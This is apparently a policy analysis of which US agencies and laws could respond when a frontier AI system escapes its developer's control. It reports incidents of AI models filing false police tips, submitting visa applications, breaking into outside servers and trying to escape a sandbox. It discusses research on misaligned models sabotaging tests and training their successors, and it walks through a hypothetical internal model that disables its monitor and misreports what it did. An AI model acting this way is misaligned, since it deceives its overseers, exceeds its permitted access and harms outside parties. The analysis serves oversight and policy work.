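The older statutes hardly apply to these incidents. Lying to a federal agency is a crime only if someone does it knowingly and wilfully. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) points out that Pennsylvania's law on false police reports similarly covers "a person" who knows he has no information. The breaches of outside companies are more serious, but the law on hacking also requires intent.

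By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most had caused no real-world harm. An agency would need to know how a company tests its models before it could tell whether such a number was alarming, because companies often try to provoke bad behaviour in tests. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs of a test that it couldn't complete any other way. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 attempts.

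### How much AI research the models do

Models inside these companies also help build their successors. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on this, but the two sets measure different things. OpenAI's August figures come from its *Research acceleration* (2026), and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the November ones. The evaluation group METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic in November.

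| Who measured | Measure | Result | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | People still supervise and approve the work |
| Anthropic | Share of new code that Claude wrote | Over 90% in November | More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress |
| OpenAI | Agent workdays for each human workday | 3.1 in mid-August, 5.7 in November | Measures running time, not results |
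| OpenAI | Successful tasks of 4 to 8 human hours that needed a person to intervene | Over half, in the six months to July | Covers only tasks with a clear outcome |
| METR | Speed of Anthropic's progress compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About double, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times | Based on tasks that are easy to check |

In Anthropic's ratings, which its own models made, Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general request. Anthropic says Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any part of research that the company measured. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy a model.

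METR's estimate is the most informative because it concerns progress rather than activity. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about this figure. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said they worked about 12 times as fast with the newest model. One person's speed on a task is weak evidence of a whole company's progress.

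The estimate also depends on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used data on three models Anthropic finished training between July and October. An earlier Anthropic estimate, made without the newest of these data, put the acceleration at 1.7 times rather than 1.9 on the same index. An agency looking only at products on the market would therefore have underestimated how fast the technology was improving.

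Human oversight hasn't grown at the same pace. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of AI activity a week on its most-used internal platform. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people then review about 50 of the records.

### The argument that internal use is especially dangerous

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made an early case for regulating internal use. Its paper *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argued that a company might automate its research with a model that was secretly pursuing its own goals. The model could gain access to more computers and influence the training of its successors. The paper also raised the concern that a company whose AI research accelerated in secret could accumulate enough power to threaten democratic institutions.

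Delaney and colleagues explain that the same model can be riskier inside the company than outside it because, internally, it may have access to training systems, security controls and model weights. A malicious employee could also exploit an internal version with fewer safeguards than the public one, so the danger doesn't depend on the model having its own goals.

By November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues, also at Apollo, were warning of a cycle in which a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, trains a more capable successor with the same fault and sabotages the tests that would reveal it. The 2026 incidents make the first step more believable, but the full cycle is still a prediction. Pistillo and colleagues also say that developers expect AI research to run without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. OpenAI has published a more modest target of an automated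 researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. Apollo tests developers' systems and could benefit from rules requiring outside assessment.

### Whether government should inspect private research

Opponents can reasonably argue that it is too early for inspection. Research methods change every few months, and an inspector who found a model evading a monitor would have no official standard for judging whether the developer had responded well enough. LawAI's Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock accept in *Radical Optionality* that early rules could stifle innovation, but they want governments to build information channels and expertise now because both take years to develop. That is a good argument for starting reporting and inspection now, but it doesn't justify detailed rules on how to train a model.

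Inspection is also intrusive, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the employer refuses them entry. Closely regulated industries such as mining and gun dealing are an exception, but AI research has no comparable history of regulation. An inspector can still get a warrant under a neutral inspection plan without suspecting the company of a violation.

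The security objection is harder to dismiss. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Confidential reports to an agency would avoid publication, but agencies can be hacked too. In 2015, the government's personnel office revealed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. An archive of several developers' research secrets would be at least as attractive to a foreign intelligence service.

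Supporters of inspection reply that the government already supervises dangerous research before anyone sells anything. Gold (2026), in *What went wrong*, contrasts the strict rules for experiments on dangerous viruses with the lack of rules on containing AI agents. Kwon and Casper add that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear facilities and that drug companies must send the FDA their plans before testing a drug on people. These regimes show that inspectors can do their jobs where there are secrets to protect, and inspecting on site means the agency doesn't need its own copy of everything.

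The comparison with pathogens is weaker when it comes to deciding what to inspect, because the government can list dangerous viruses in advance, whereas a developer may not know that a model is dangerous until after training it. A rule for AI would have to use some other threshold, such as computing power, and would cover many harmless models. Congress created the pathogen and nuclear regimes by statute, so they are precedents for a new law and don't give any agency power over AI research today.

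Pistillo and colleagues suggest a less intrusive test. A developer would plant flaws in its agents' work and report how many both the AI monitors and the human reviewers missed. The Transportation Security Administration already tests airport screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray screens. An agency could use the results to judge whether a developer's oversight works, without seeing the developer's research. But it would need a way to check that the developer hadn't planted only easy flaws.

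### What an agency can learn today

Without a new statute, agencies depend mainly on what developers choose to disclose. Developers publish safety reports on individual models, but these usually contain little about how the company organises its research. The reports can also be unconvincing. For example, METR (2026) found that the research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not provide adequate evidence for its conclusion.

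Outsiders can learn more if a developer invites them in. METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic, with access to unreleased models' test results and interviews with staff. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, a planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety was dropped partway through. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that an invitation matters for internal use because outsiders often can't judge the risks without direct access to the developer's systems.

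On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers that immediate disclosure of incidents was "not optional". Its statement named no penalty for failing to disclose them. The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic five days later were legally compulsory, but Engadget reports that they concerned possible consumer protection violations. A developer could object to questions about a research model that no consumer had used.

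Kwon and Casper call the resulting problem circular, because a regulator needs information to begin an inquiry but can get that information only through the inquiry. For an internal model, the information would most likely come from an employee who contacts an agency. Commerce could then demand records under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, if the Act was in force, and the SEC could investigate if the developer had misled investors.

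Neither agency could use those powers to make the developer stop using the model. Even an order against that model might do less than expected, because the developer could move its research to another internal model that the agency didn't know about. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's hacking capabilities. The computing power it gave to Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59 percent in a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

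## Loss of control and the lack of a responsible federal agency

No federal statute makes any agency responsible for dealing with a loss of control over an AI system. Airlines report crashes to the National Transportation Safety Board, and power companies report reactor faults to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but an employee who saw an internal model evading its developer's oversight would first have to work out whom in the federal government to tell.

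### Five marks of a responsible agency

It makes sense to hold an agency responsible for a risk only if the agency has:

- a mandate to watch for the risk
- access to information, even when companies would rather not share it
- technical staff who can judge that information
- the power to order a stop
- a duty to respond when it learns of a danger

Even agencies with strong powers often have no duty to use them. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the FDA to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The FDA declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Unless Congress had told it when to act, an agency with the power to intervene could therefore learn that a developer had lost control of a model and lawfully do nothing.

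The NRC comes close to having all five marks. It has nearly 3,000 staff, including resident inspectors. An operator must call the agency within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of many lesser events. Congress requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection of the public, although courts leave most individual enforcement decisions to the agency.

In March 1987, the NRC learned that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. About a week later it ordered the plant to shut down, although there had been no accident, and neither reactor restarted for about two years. As in the internal-model case, oversight had failed before anyone was hurt. The NRC could act because it licenses reactors. A similar regime for AI would be harder to run, since critics complain that the NRC's reviews are slow and costly even though it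 knows fairly well how reactors fail.

### Six agencies with part of the job

No federal agency has a role in AI close to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's role in nuclear power. The best candidates for such a role are CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre; BIS, its export control bureau; the Energy Department; CISA, the cybersecurity agency; the FBI; and the FTC.

| Agency | Mandate | Information | Technical staff | Power to stop | Duty to respond |
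|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Partly: tests models | No: developers volunteer it | Partly: skilled but few | No | No |
| BIS | No: exports | Partly: exports, and section 705 if in force | No: leaves model risks to CAISI | Partly: foreign access | No |
| Energy Department | Partly: nuclear risks | Partly: suspected nuclear secrets | Yes: national laboratories | Partly: nuclear secrets | No |
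| CISA | Partly: cyber threats | Partly: incident reports, once its rule takes effect | Partly: cybersecurity | No | Partly: must review those reports |
| FBI | No: crimes | Partly: with evidence of a crime | Partly: hacking investigators | Partly: can seize evidence | No |
| FTC | No: consumer harm | Yes: compulsory demands | No: few AI specialists | Partly: court order if injury is likely | No |

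CAISI works most directly on the problem but has the weakest legal position. The Commerce Department created it in 2023 without a statute of its own. It began as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which does research and writes voluntary standards. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

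The centre gets $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and roughly 1 percent of the NRC's. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has run the centre since. The centre has also stopped publishing its model assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

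Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could soften findings to please the industry, while others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1974. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, so Congress broke it up and made the NRC a separate regulator.

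The Energy Department has the strongest scientific staff, with tens of thousands of people at its national laboratories, and it has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. But it can act under the Atomic Energy Act only where nuclear secrets or materials are involved. BIS has just several hundred employees, yet it is the only agency on the list to have forced a frontier model offline. Its head leaves the assessment of models' risks to CAISI, a centre with no powers of its own.

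CISA, which Congress established in 2018, had about 3,400 staff at the start of 2025 and lost roughly a third of them that year. The FBI has over 35,000 employees, but it investigates crimes, and the public record shows no charges over the Hugging Face break-in. The FTC has a little over 1,000 people for all its consumer protection and competition work. It has demanded records from developers, but it has no standing instruction to look for models that evade control.

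### What the executive branch built in 2026

Trump's first step was Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. It also required officials to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

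Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note, calls the order voluntary in form but says it builds significant institutions. Those institutions are not designed for loss of control. A test of hacking ability can't show whether a developer has a model under control, and the 30-day period is tied to a release, so the government may never see a model that stays inside the company. A developer can volunteer a model still under development, but the order rules out reading its frontier-model section as authority for mandatory licensing or approval. The order did not change other statutes, so Commerce could still use export law against Anthropic ten days later.

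On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It comes closer to addressing loss of control because the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, and to ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. Under the accord, an internal team at each company checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and a committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length.

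The Accord creates no new law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. An auditor who found that a company had lost control of a model would report to that company's board, which might not tell the government. The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the promises into law.

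The companies had not put all of this in place by early December. On 3 December they agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have board committees review compliance by then. A company that falsely told customers it was keeping these promises might face an FTC deception case, but one that openly withdrew from the Accord would not break any law.

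### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

The Force made its "not optional" demand for disclosure five days later, after Anthropic reported that its models had submitted visa applications and a false police tip. According to *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, the statement applied to every AI company. It told them to repair any damage quickly and cooperate with federal and state police, and warned that the Force would not tolerate late reports. The original report, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and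 Fried, 2026), called this a mandate, but the statement gave no enforcement mechanism.

No federal statute requires AI companies in general to disclose such incidents, and a White House task force can't create that duty by announcing it. On 17 October, Clayton cited the visa applications to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He therefore seemed to accept that the demand of 9 October had not created a legal duty to report. Companies may comply anyway because they saw what Commerce did to Anthropic in June.

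CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the Force gave itself 120 days at its first meeting, on 15 October, and set up three committees. Michael leads the one on incident reporting, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure and Ferguson the one on law enforcement. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, so the Force must rely on their statutes, which are limited by requirements such as consumer injury and criminal intent. The meeting's agenda included "model control and accountability", but NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* says that members discussed no new laws or rules.

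Michael's task is to design a process for developers to warn the government of breaches and similar incidents. The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of a security company, objects that the practices are written mainly for developers, although about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. The practices also exclude cases in which an attacker's hidden instructions caused the model's behaviour. That exclusion makes sense for studying misaligned models, but victims need a warning in those cases too.

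The Justice Department formed its own task force under a memorandum of 13 October. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force includes the FBI and coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI. The memorandum emphasises misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, which does not include an internal model acting against its developer's wishes.

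### The internal-model case, hour by hour

Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday in December 2026, an engineer finds that an internal model has switched off a monitoring system and produced a false account of what it did. The model has not reached any outside computers or produced nuclear secrets.

The engineer tells her manager, who can have the model shut down immediately if the company's kill switch works. OpenAI's didn't work in September. Federal law doesn't require her company to try to shut the model down.

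By 8 p.m. the company's lawyers are checking whether it must notify anyone. CISA's reporting rule is not yet in force, and the SEC's four-day disclosure deadline applies only if the company is publicly traded and considers the incident material.

California's 2025 law imposes the clearest duty. A developer must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if a model deceives the developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The lawyers could argue that one disabled monitor doesn't meet the conditions for either report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, reports that California officials considered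 even the Hugging Face break-in to be below the threshold for mandatory reporting. The law doesn't give the office the power to shut the model down.

At 10 p.m. a cautious executive calls CAISI and Michael's office anyway. CAISI's staff can offer advice and ask to test the model, but they can't require the company to cooperate. On Saturday morning Clayton asks the company to stop using the model. The company would probably agree, since OpenAI paused its most capable models voluntarily in September and no developer wants a public dispute with the White House over a model that disables its monitors.

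If the company refuses, the Commerce Secretary could send an export letter that afternoon under the 2018 statute he used in June, but the letter would stop only the company's foreign employees. The Justice Department could apply for a search warrant, but a judge would need probable cause of a crime, and it isn't a crime to run a model that doesn't follow instructions.

On Monday, the FTC's two commissioners could vote to seek an injunction under the FTC Act, but they would again have to show a likely injury to consumers. If the Defense Production Act is in force, it might let the president redirect the company's computers to other work. The president could use emergency economic powers only in response to a foreign threat.

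The most direct option is the president's unused emergency power under the Communications Act of 1934, which might let him close the company's data centres. The company would sue, arguing that Congress intended the power for radio stations. It might well win, though perhaps not quickly. When President Truman seized the steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court did not rule the seizure unlawful until 2 June. An unlawful shutdown could therefore last for weeks if the company obeyed while it sued and no judge suspended the order sooner. The government's best chance of stopping the model would then depend on the president's willingness to use the power in a way that courts might reject.

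### Whether coordination is enough

Clayton told an interviewer that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". The case for using existing agencies is that loss of control can involve hacking, biology, exports and financial fraud, and a new agency would struggle to hire experts in all four. The Force can bring together officials who already have that expertise, and it held its first meeting 11 days after Trump announced it. If Michael's process works, developers will also know whom to call. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record, which seems right whichever agency is in charge.

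Industry could take on part of the work. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow the leading companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar organisation for American stockbrokers. Federal law requires most brokers to join that organisation and gives the commission authority over its rules. Without such a law, an AI organisation couldn't stop a developer from leaving when a standard became expensive.

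Coordination also can't give officials a power that none of them has. Even if Clayton had every relevant official in the room that Saturday morning, no statute would let them order an American company to stop using its own model because the company had lost control of it.

Shared responsibility also makes it harder to hold anyone to account. Before the 2008 financial crisis, seven federal agencies shared the job of protecting borrowers, and it was not the main task of any of them. Congress moved most of that work to a single new bureau in 2010. Officials have not had to explain why the government missed the warning signs at OpenAI in May 2026, because none of them was responsible for watching for such signs.

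A single agency could still fail if it were short of staff, became too friendly with developers or followed the president's wishes too closely. Even the NRC's independence is limited, as Trump showed by dismissing one of its commissioners in June 2025. But Congress would know whose budget to increase and whom to question after a failure, whereas the Super Intelligence Force is due to finish its work in February 2027.

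## Which harms fall between agencies and what new legislation would have to add

The table lists the conclusions for the three test cases. "Before harm" means the government could use the power in time to prevent injury or damage, though often only under the condition stated.

| Power | Pathogen case | Break-in case | Internal-model case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC consumer protection | Before harm, if the developer made false promises or a court accepts a low probability | After harm | Before harm, if the developer publicly claimed to have control |
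| Product recalls | Before harm, in the unlikely event that a chatbot is an "article" | Not at all | Not at all |
| Weapons crimes | Before harm against the novice; against the developer only if it knew his plan | Not at all | Not at all |
| Atomic Energy Act | Not at all | Not at all | Before harm, if the model produced nuclear secrets |
| Export controls | Before harm, for foreign users | Not at all | Before harm, for foreign employees |
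| Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | Before harm, for information only | After harm, for information only | Before harm, for information only |
| Emergency economic powers | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| Federal purchasing | Before harm, by refusing to buy | After harm, by excluding the supplier | Not at all |
| Infrastructure security rules | Not at all | Not at all | Before harm, for information only, if the evasion counts as a cyber incident |
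| Computer crime law | Not at all | After harm, if someone intended the access | Not at all |
| Rules on business customers | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |

Section 705 works only while the Defense Production Act is in force, and the cyber incident rule had not taken effect by early December 2026. The table leaves out securities law, which helps only if a developer has misled investors. It also leaves out the president's 1934 power over communications, which is untested.

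No entry for the break-in reads "before harm" because no agency was responsible for checking OpenAI's sandbox. The other two columns make agency authority look stronger than it is. Agencies have little power over a developer that honestly describes weak safeguards and sells only to Americans, and they can't make a company stop using an internal model it no longer controls.

To close these gaps, Congress would have to require information before release, set a safety standard, let someone halt a model through a fair process, and make one body responsible for the risk.

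### Information before release

Some states already require part of this. Under California's 2025 law, the largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's 15 days. Illinois's law also requires independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* treats as the main difference from the other two.

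The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would put much of this into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four other House members on 23 July 2026, according to Obernolte's office (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would have extra duties. The heaviest duties would begin at $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue.

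Every covered developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. These incidents include a loss of control and a model deceiving its developer, the latter on much the same terms as in California. Companies in the two upper tiers would also send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use, usually every three months.

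In the internal-model case, the developer would probably have three days to report, though its lawyers would have some room to dispute this because the bill doesn't define loss of control. In the break-in case, the deadline would have run from OpenAI's alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI could have reported earlier only if its staff had understood the warning signs in May, which they didn't.

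Other proposals go further on reporting. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would also cover dangerous hacking capabilities, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe self-improvement, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a separate House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would require certain developers to report to the Commerce Secretary.

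Employees may notice a problem that their managers would prefer not to report. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee could use the confidential channel that the bill opens to the public, but only to report a safety incident. Commerce wouldn't have to read her report. The bill also wouldn't protect her from dismissal, whereas California's law protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers.

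### A safety standard

Reports are of limited use unless someone can assess whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an outside verifier, licensed by Commerce, to judge whether their precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The risk has to be foreseeable and material but, unlike an injury under the FTC's unfairness test, doesn't have to be likely.

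A popular model could pass this test easily. Suppose a model is worth $3 billion a year to its users and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $500 billion catastrophe. The expected annual loss is $500 million, a sixth of the benefit. Under the bill's wording, the model would pass even if a $1 million precaution could eliminate the risk, because the test compares the risk with the benefits of the entire model and not with the cost of making it safer.

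Failing the test would not automatically break the law. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for violations such as refusing to hire a verifier or withholding records, but none for inadequate safeguards themselves. Commerce would decide by regulation when a developer must correct a weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that no current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, which is largely true of the FRONTIER Act.

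Cantwell's framework is stronger on this point. National Law Review reports that it calls for independent audits before release and enforceable safety standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. But it is a set of six principles, not a bill, and it doesn't specify who would punish a violation or how.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers to put advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before deployment. A company that deployed a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department has the scientists for this work, but a testing programme still needs a rule about which results are bad enough to keep a model off the market.

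Congress could also leave the standard to the courts. Trahan's discussion draft of the CLAIM Act would let people sue a developer in federal court when its AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person had done it. This would remove much of the difficulty of proving intent in the break-in case, because Hugging Face would no longer have to prove that one of the developer's employees meant the agents to enter its servers. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have a similar bill on hacking by AI agents. Neither proposal would do much about a catastrophe that costs more than the developer can pay.

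### A power to halt a model

The FRONTIER Act's most important addition is an emergency order that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must meet thresholds for casualties and damage that are close to California's. It must also come from the model helping with a weapon, committing crimes such as cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

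A provisional order could take effect as soon as the developer received it and would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to support the order with evidence. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. A company that defied an order for a year could owe $3.65 billion for a single continuing violation, compared with about $19 million for defying an FTC order. People who wilfully defied one of the Secretary's orders could go to prison for up to ten years.

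In the internal-model case, the Secretary could therefore order the company to stop on Saturday afternoon, and the order would bind American staff as well as foreign ones. The order would normally cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's output, making it harder for the developer to continue the same work under another name.

Anthropic has drafted its own AI safety bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under the bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be near-term and involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

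The draft would bind Anthropic, but it would also have protected the company from the export order of June 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that each of the three leading developers has published a blueprint for federal legislation. The blueprints are worth reading because the developers have technical knowledge, but each company has an interest in where the law sets the threshold for shutting down its own product.

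The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote, would require developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems, according to Crowell & Moring. OpenAI's automatic kill switch failed in September 2026, so a legal duty to keep one working would be useful, particularly if compliance were tested. The Homeland Security Secretary could also order a shutdown, but only when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, which would be too late to protect people harmed by the first incident.

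### A responsible office

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, license the verifiers and review developers' incident reports. Engineers and company lawyers could contact this official with questions, and Congress could question the official after a failure.

The bill does little to equip that official, as a post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, argues. The bill sets no minimum staff and authorises no budget, and the fees it would charge developers would pay only for running a register of companies. An earlier discussion draft from June 2026 would have given Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year, ten times its current funding, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

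Much of the new system would also take time to start. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, Commerce would have until 30 June to open the reporting channel and write rules for developers' safety plans. Developers would have until January 2028 to adopt those plans. Once the first available verifier was licensed, the largest developers would have a year to hire one, so their first outside assessments might not come until the second half of 2028. But from the first day, the Secretary could issue emergency orders, and developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model they released.

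### Amending old laws, building an agency or regulating companies

Congress could instead amend existing statutes one at a time. It could make section 705 permanent, let the FTC act on improbable but enormous injuries, extend the reporting duty in product safety law to unreleased models, and give BIS the power over remote access proposed in the Remote Access Security Act. Each amendment would be fairly short, and agencies could rely on existing staff and precedents. But developers would still answer to several agencies whose authority applies under different conditions, and none of these changes would let an agency stop an American company from using its own model.

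A new agency could have a single mission and some independence from the White House. A 2024 Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have set up an AI Safety Review Office inside Commerce. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would go further and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Without a pause, developers would continue their work while the agency hired staff. The consumer finance bureau that Congress created in July 2010 took a year to open. Enlarging an office in Commerce would be quicker, but its head would work for a Secretary who also promotes American business.

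Ball and Ramakrishnan focus more on whom a law should cover than on who should enforce it. They argue that it should apply to companies that spend a great deal on AI research, regardless of any particular model's characteristics. Their main example of regulating by model characteristics is SB 1047, a California bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from spending longer on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

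Training computation is also becoming hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computing power used to generate training data or run failed experiments. They also imagine a large model discovering a more efficient design for a smaller one. The smaller model might be just as dangerous but need too little computation to qualify.

The FRONTIER Act adopts only half of their solution. It sorts companies by spending and revenue, but its duties and emergency orders apply only to models above 10²⁶ operations. Commerce could raise that threshold but not lower it. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a developer could match a 2026 model that needed 10²⁶ operations with an eighth of that computation in 2029, and the new model would not be subject to those duties or orders.

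A spending threshold could miss a small company that obtains a dangerous model cheaply, for instance by modifying published weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on models and uses would still have a role. But spending is probably the better main test for now, because frontier development is expensive and, by their count, few American companies do it.

### Innovation

The most common objection is that regulation would slow American developers and help China. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, makes a related argument for a single federal law, warning that 50 state laws could let China get ahead. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue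 the trade group expects from faster use of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, and it covers state AI laws in general, most of which are unrelated to catastrophic risk.

The cost of a narrow frontier law would fall mainly on companies already spending billions. The Foundation for American Innovation also supports licensing verifiers because their methods can change without a new act of Congress. Fathom, another supporter, points out that verifiers would compete and could lose their licences for unreliable work.

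But competition could also make verifiers more lenient, because developers would choose and pay them. Credit rating agencies competed for banks' business in a similar way before the 2008 crisis. The bill would require rules on conflicts of interest, but it would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to do the checking at first because an independent private market for verification doesn't exist yet.

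### Political misuse

In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary restricted two models by letter without explaining the danger, and the FRONTIER Act would give the same official a stronger power, the emergency order. Supporters can reply that the Secretary would have to state a basis for each order, defend it at a hearing and tell Congress within three days. Emergency orders would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

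These protections are useful, but they would not have helped Anthropic much in June. A provisional order can last 45 days, and courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The export order lasted 18 days. The word "imminent" may not restrain a Secretary much either, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a risk can be present for years. The Secretary could also keep using export law by giving another reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign intelligence services.

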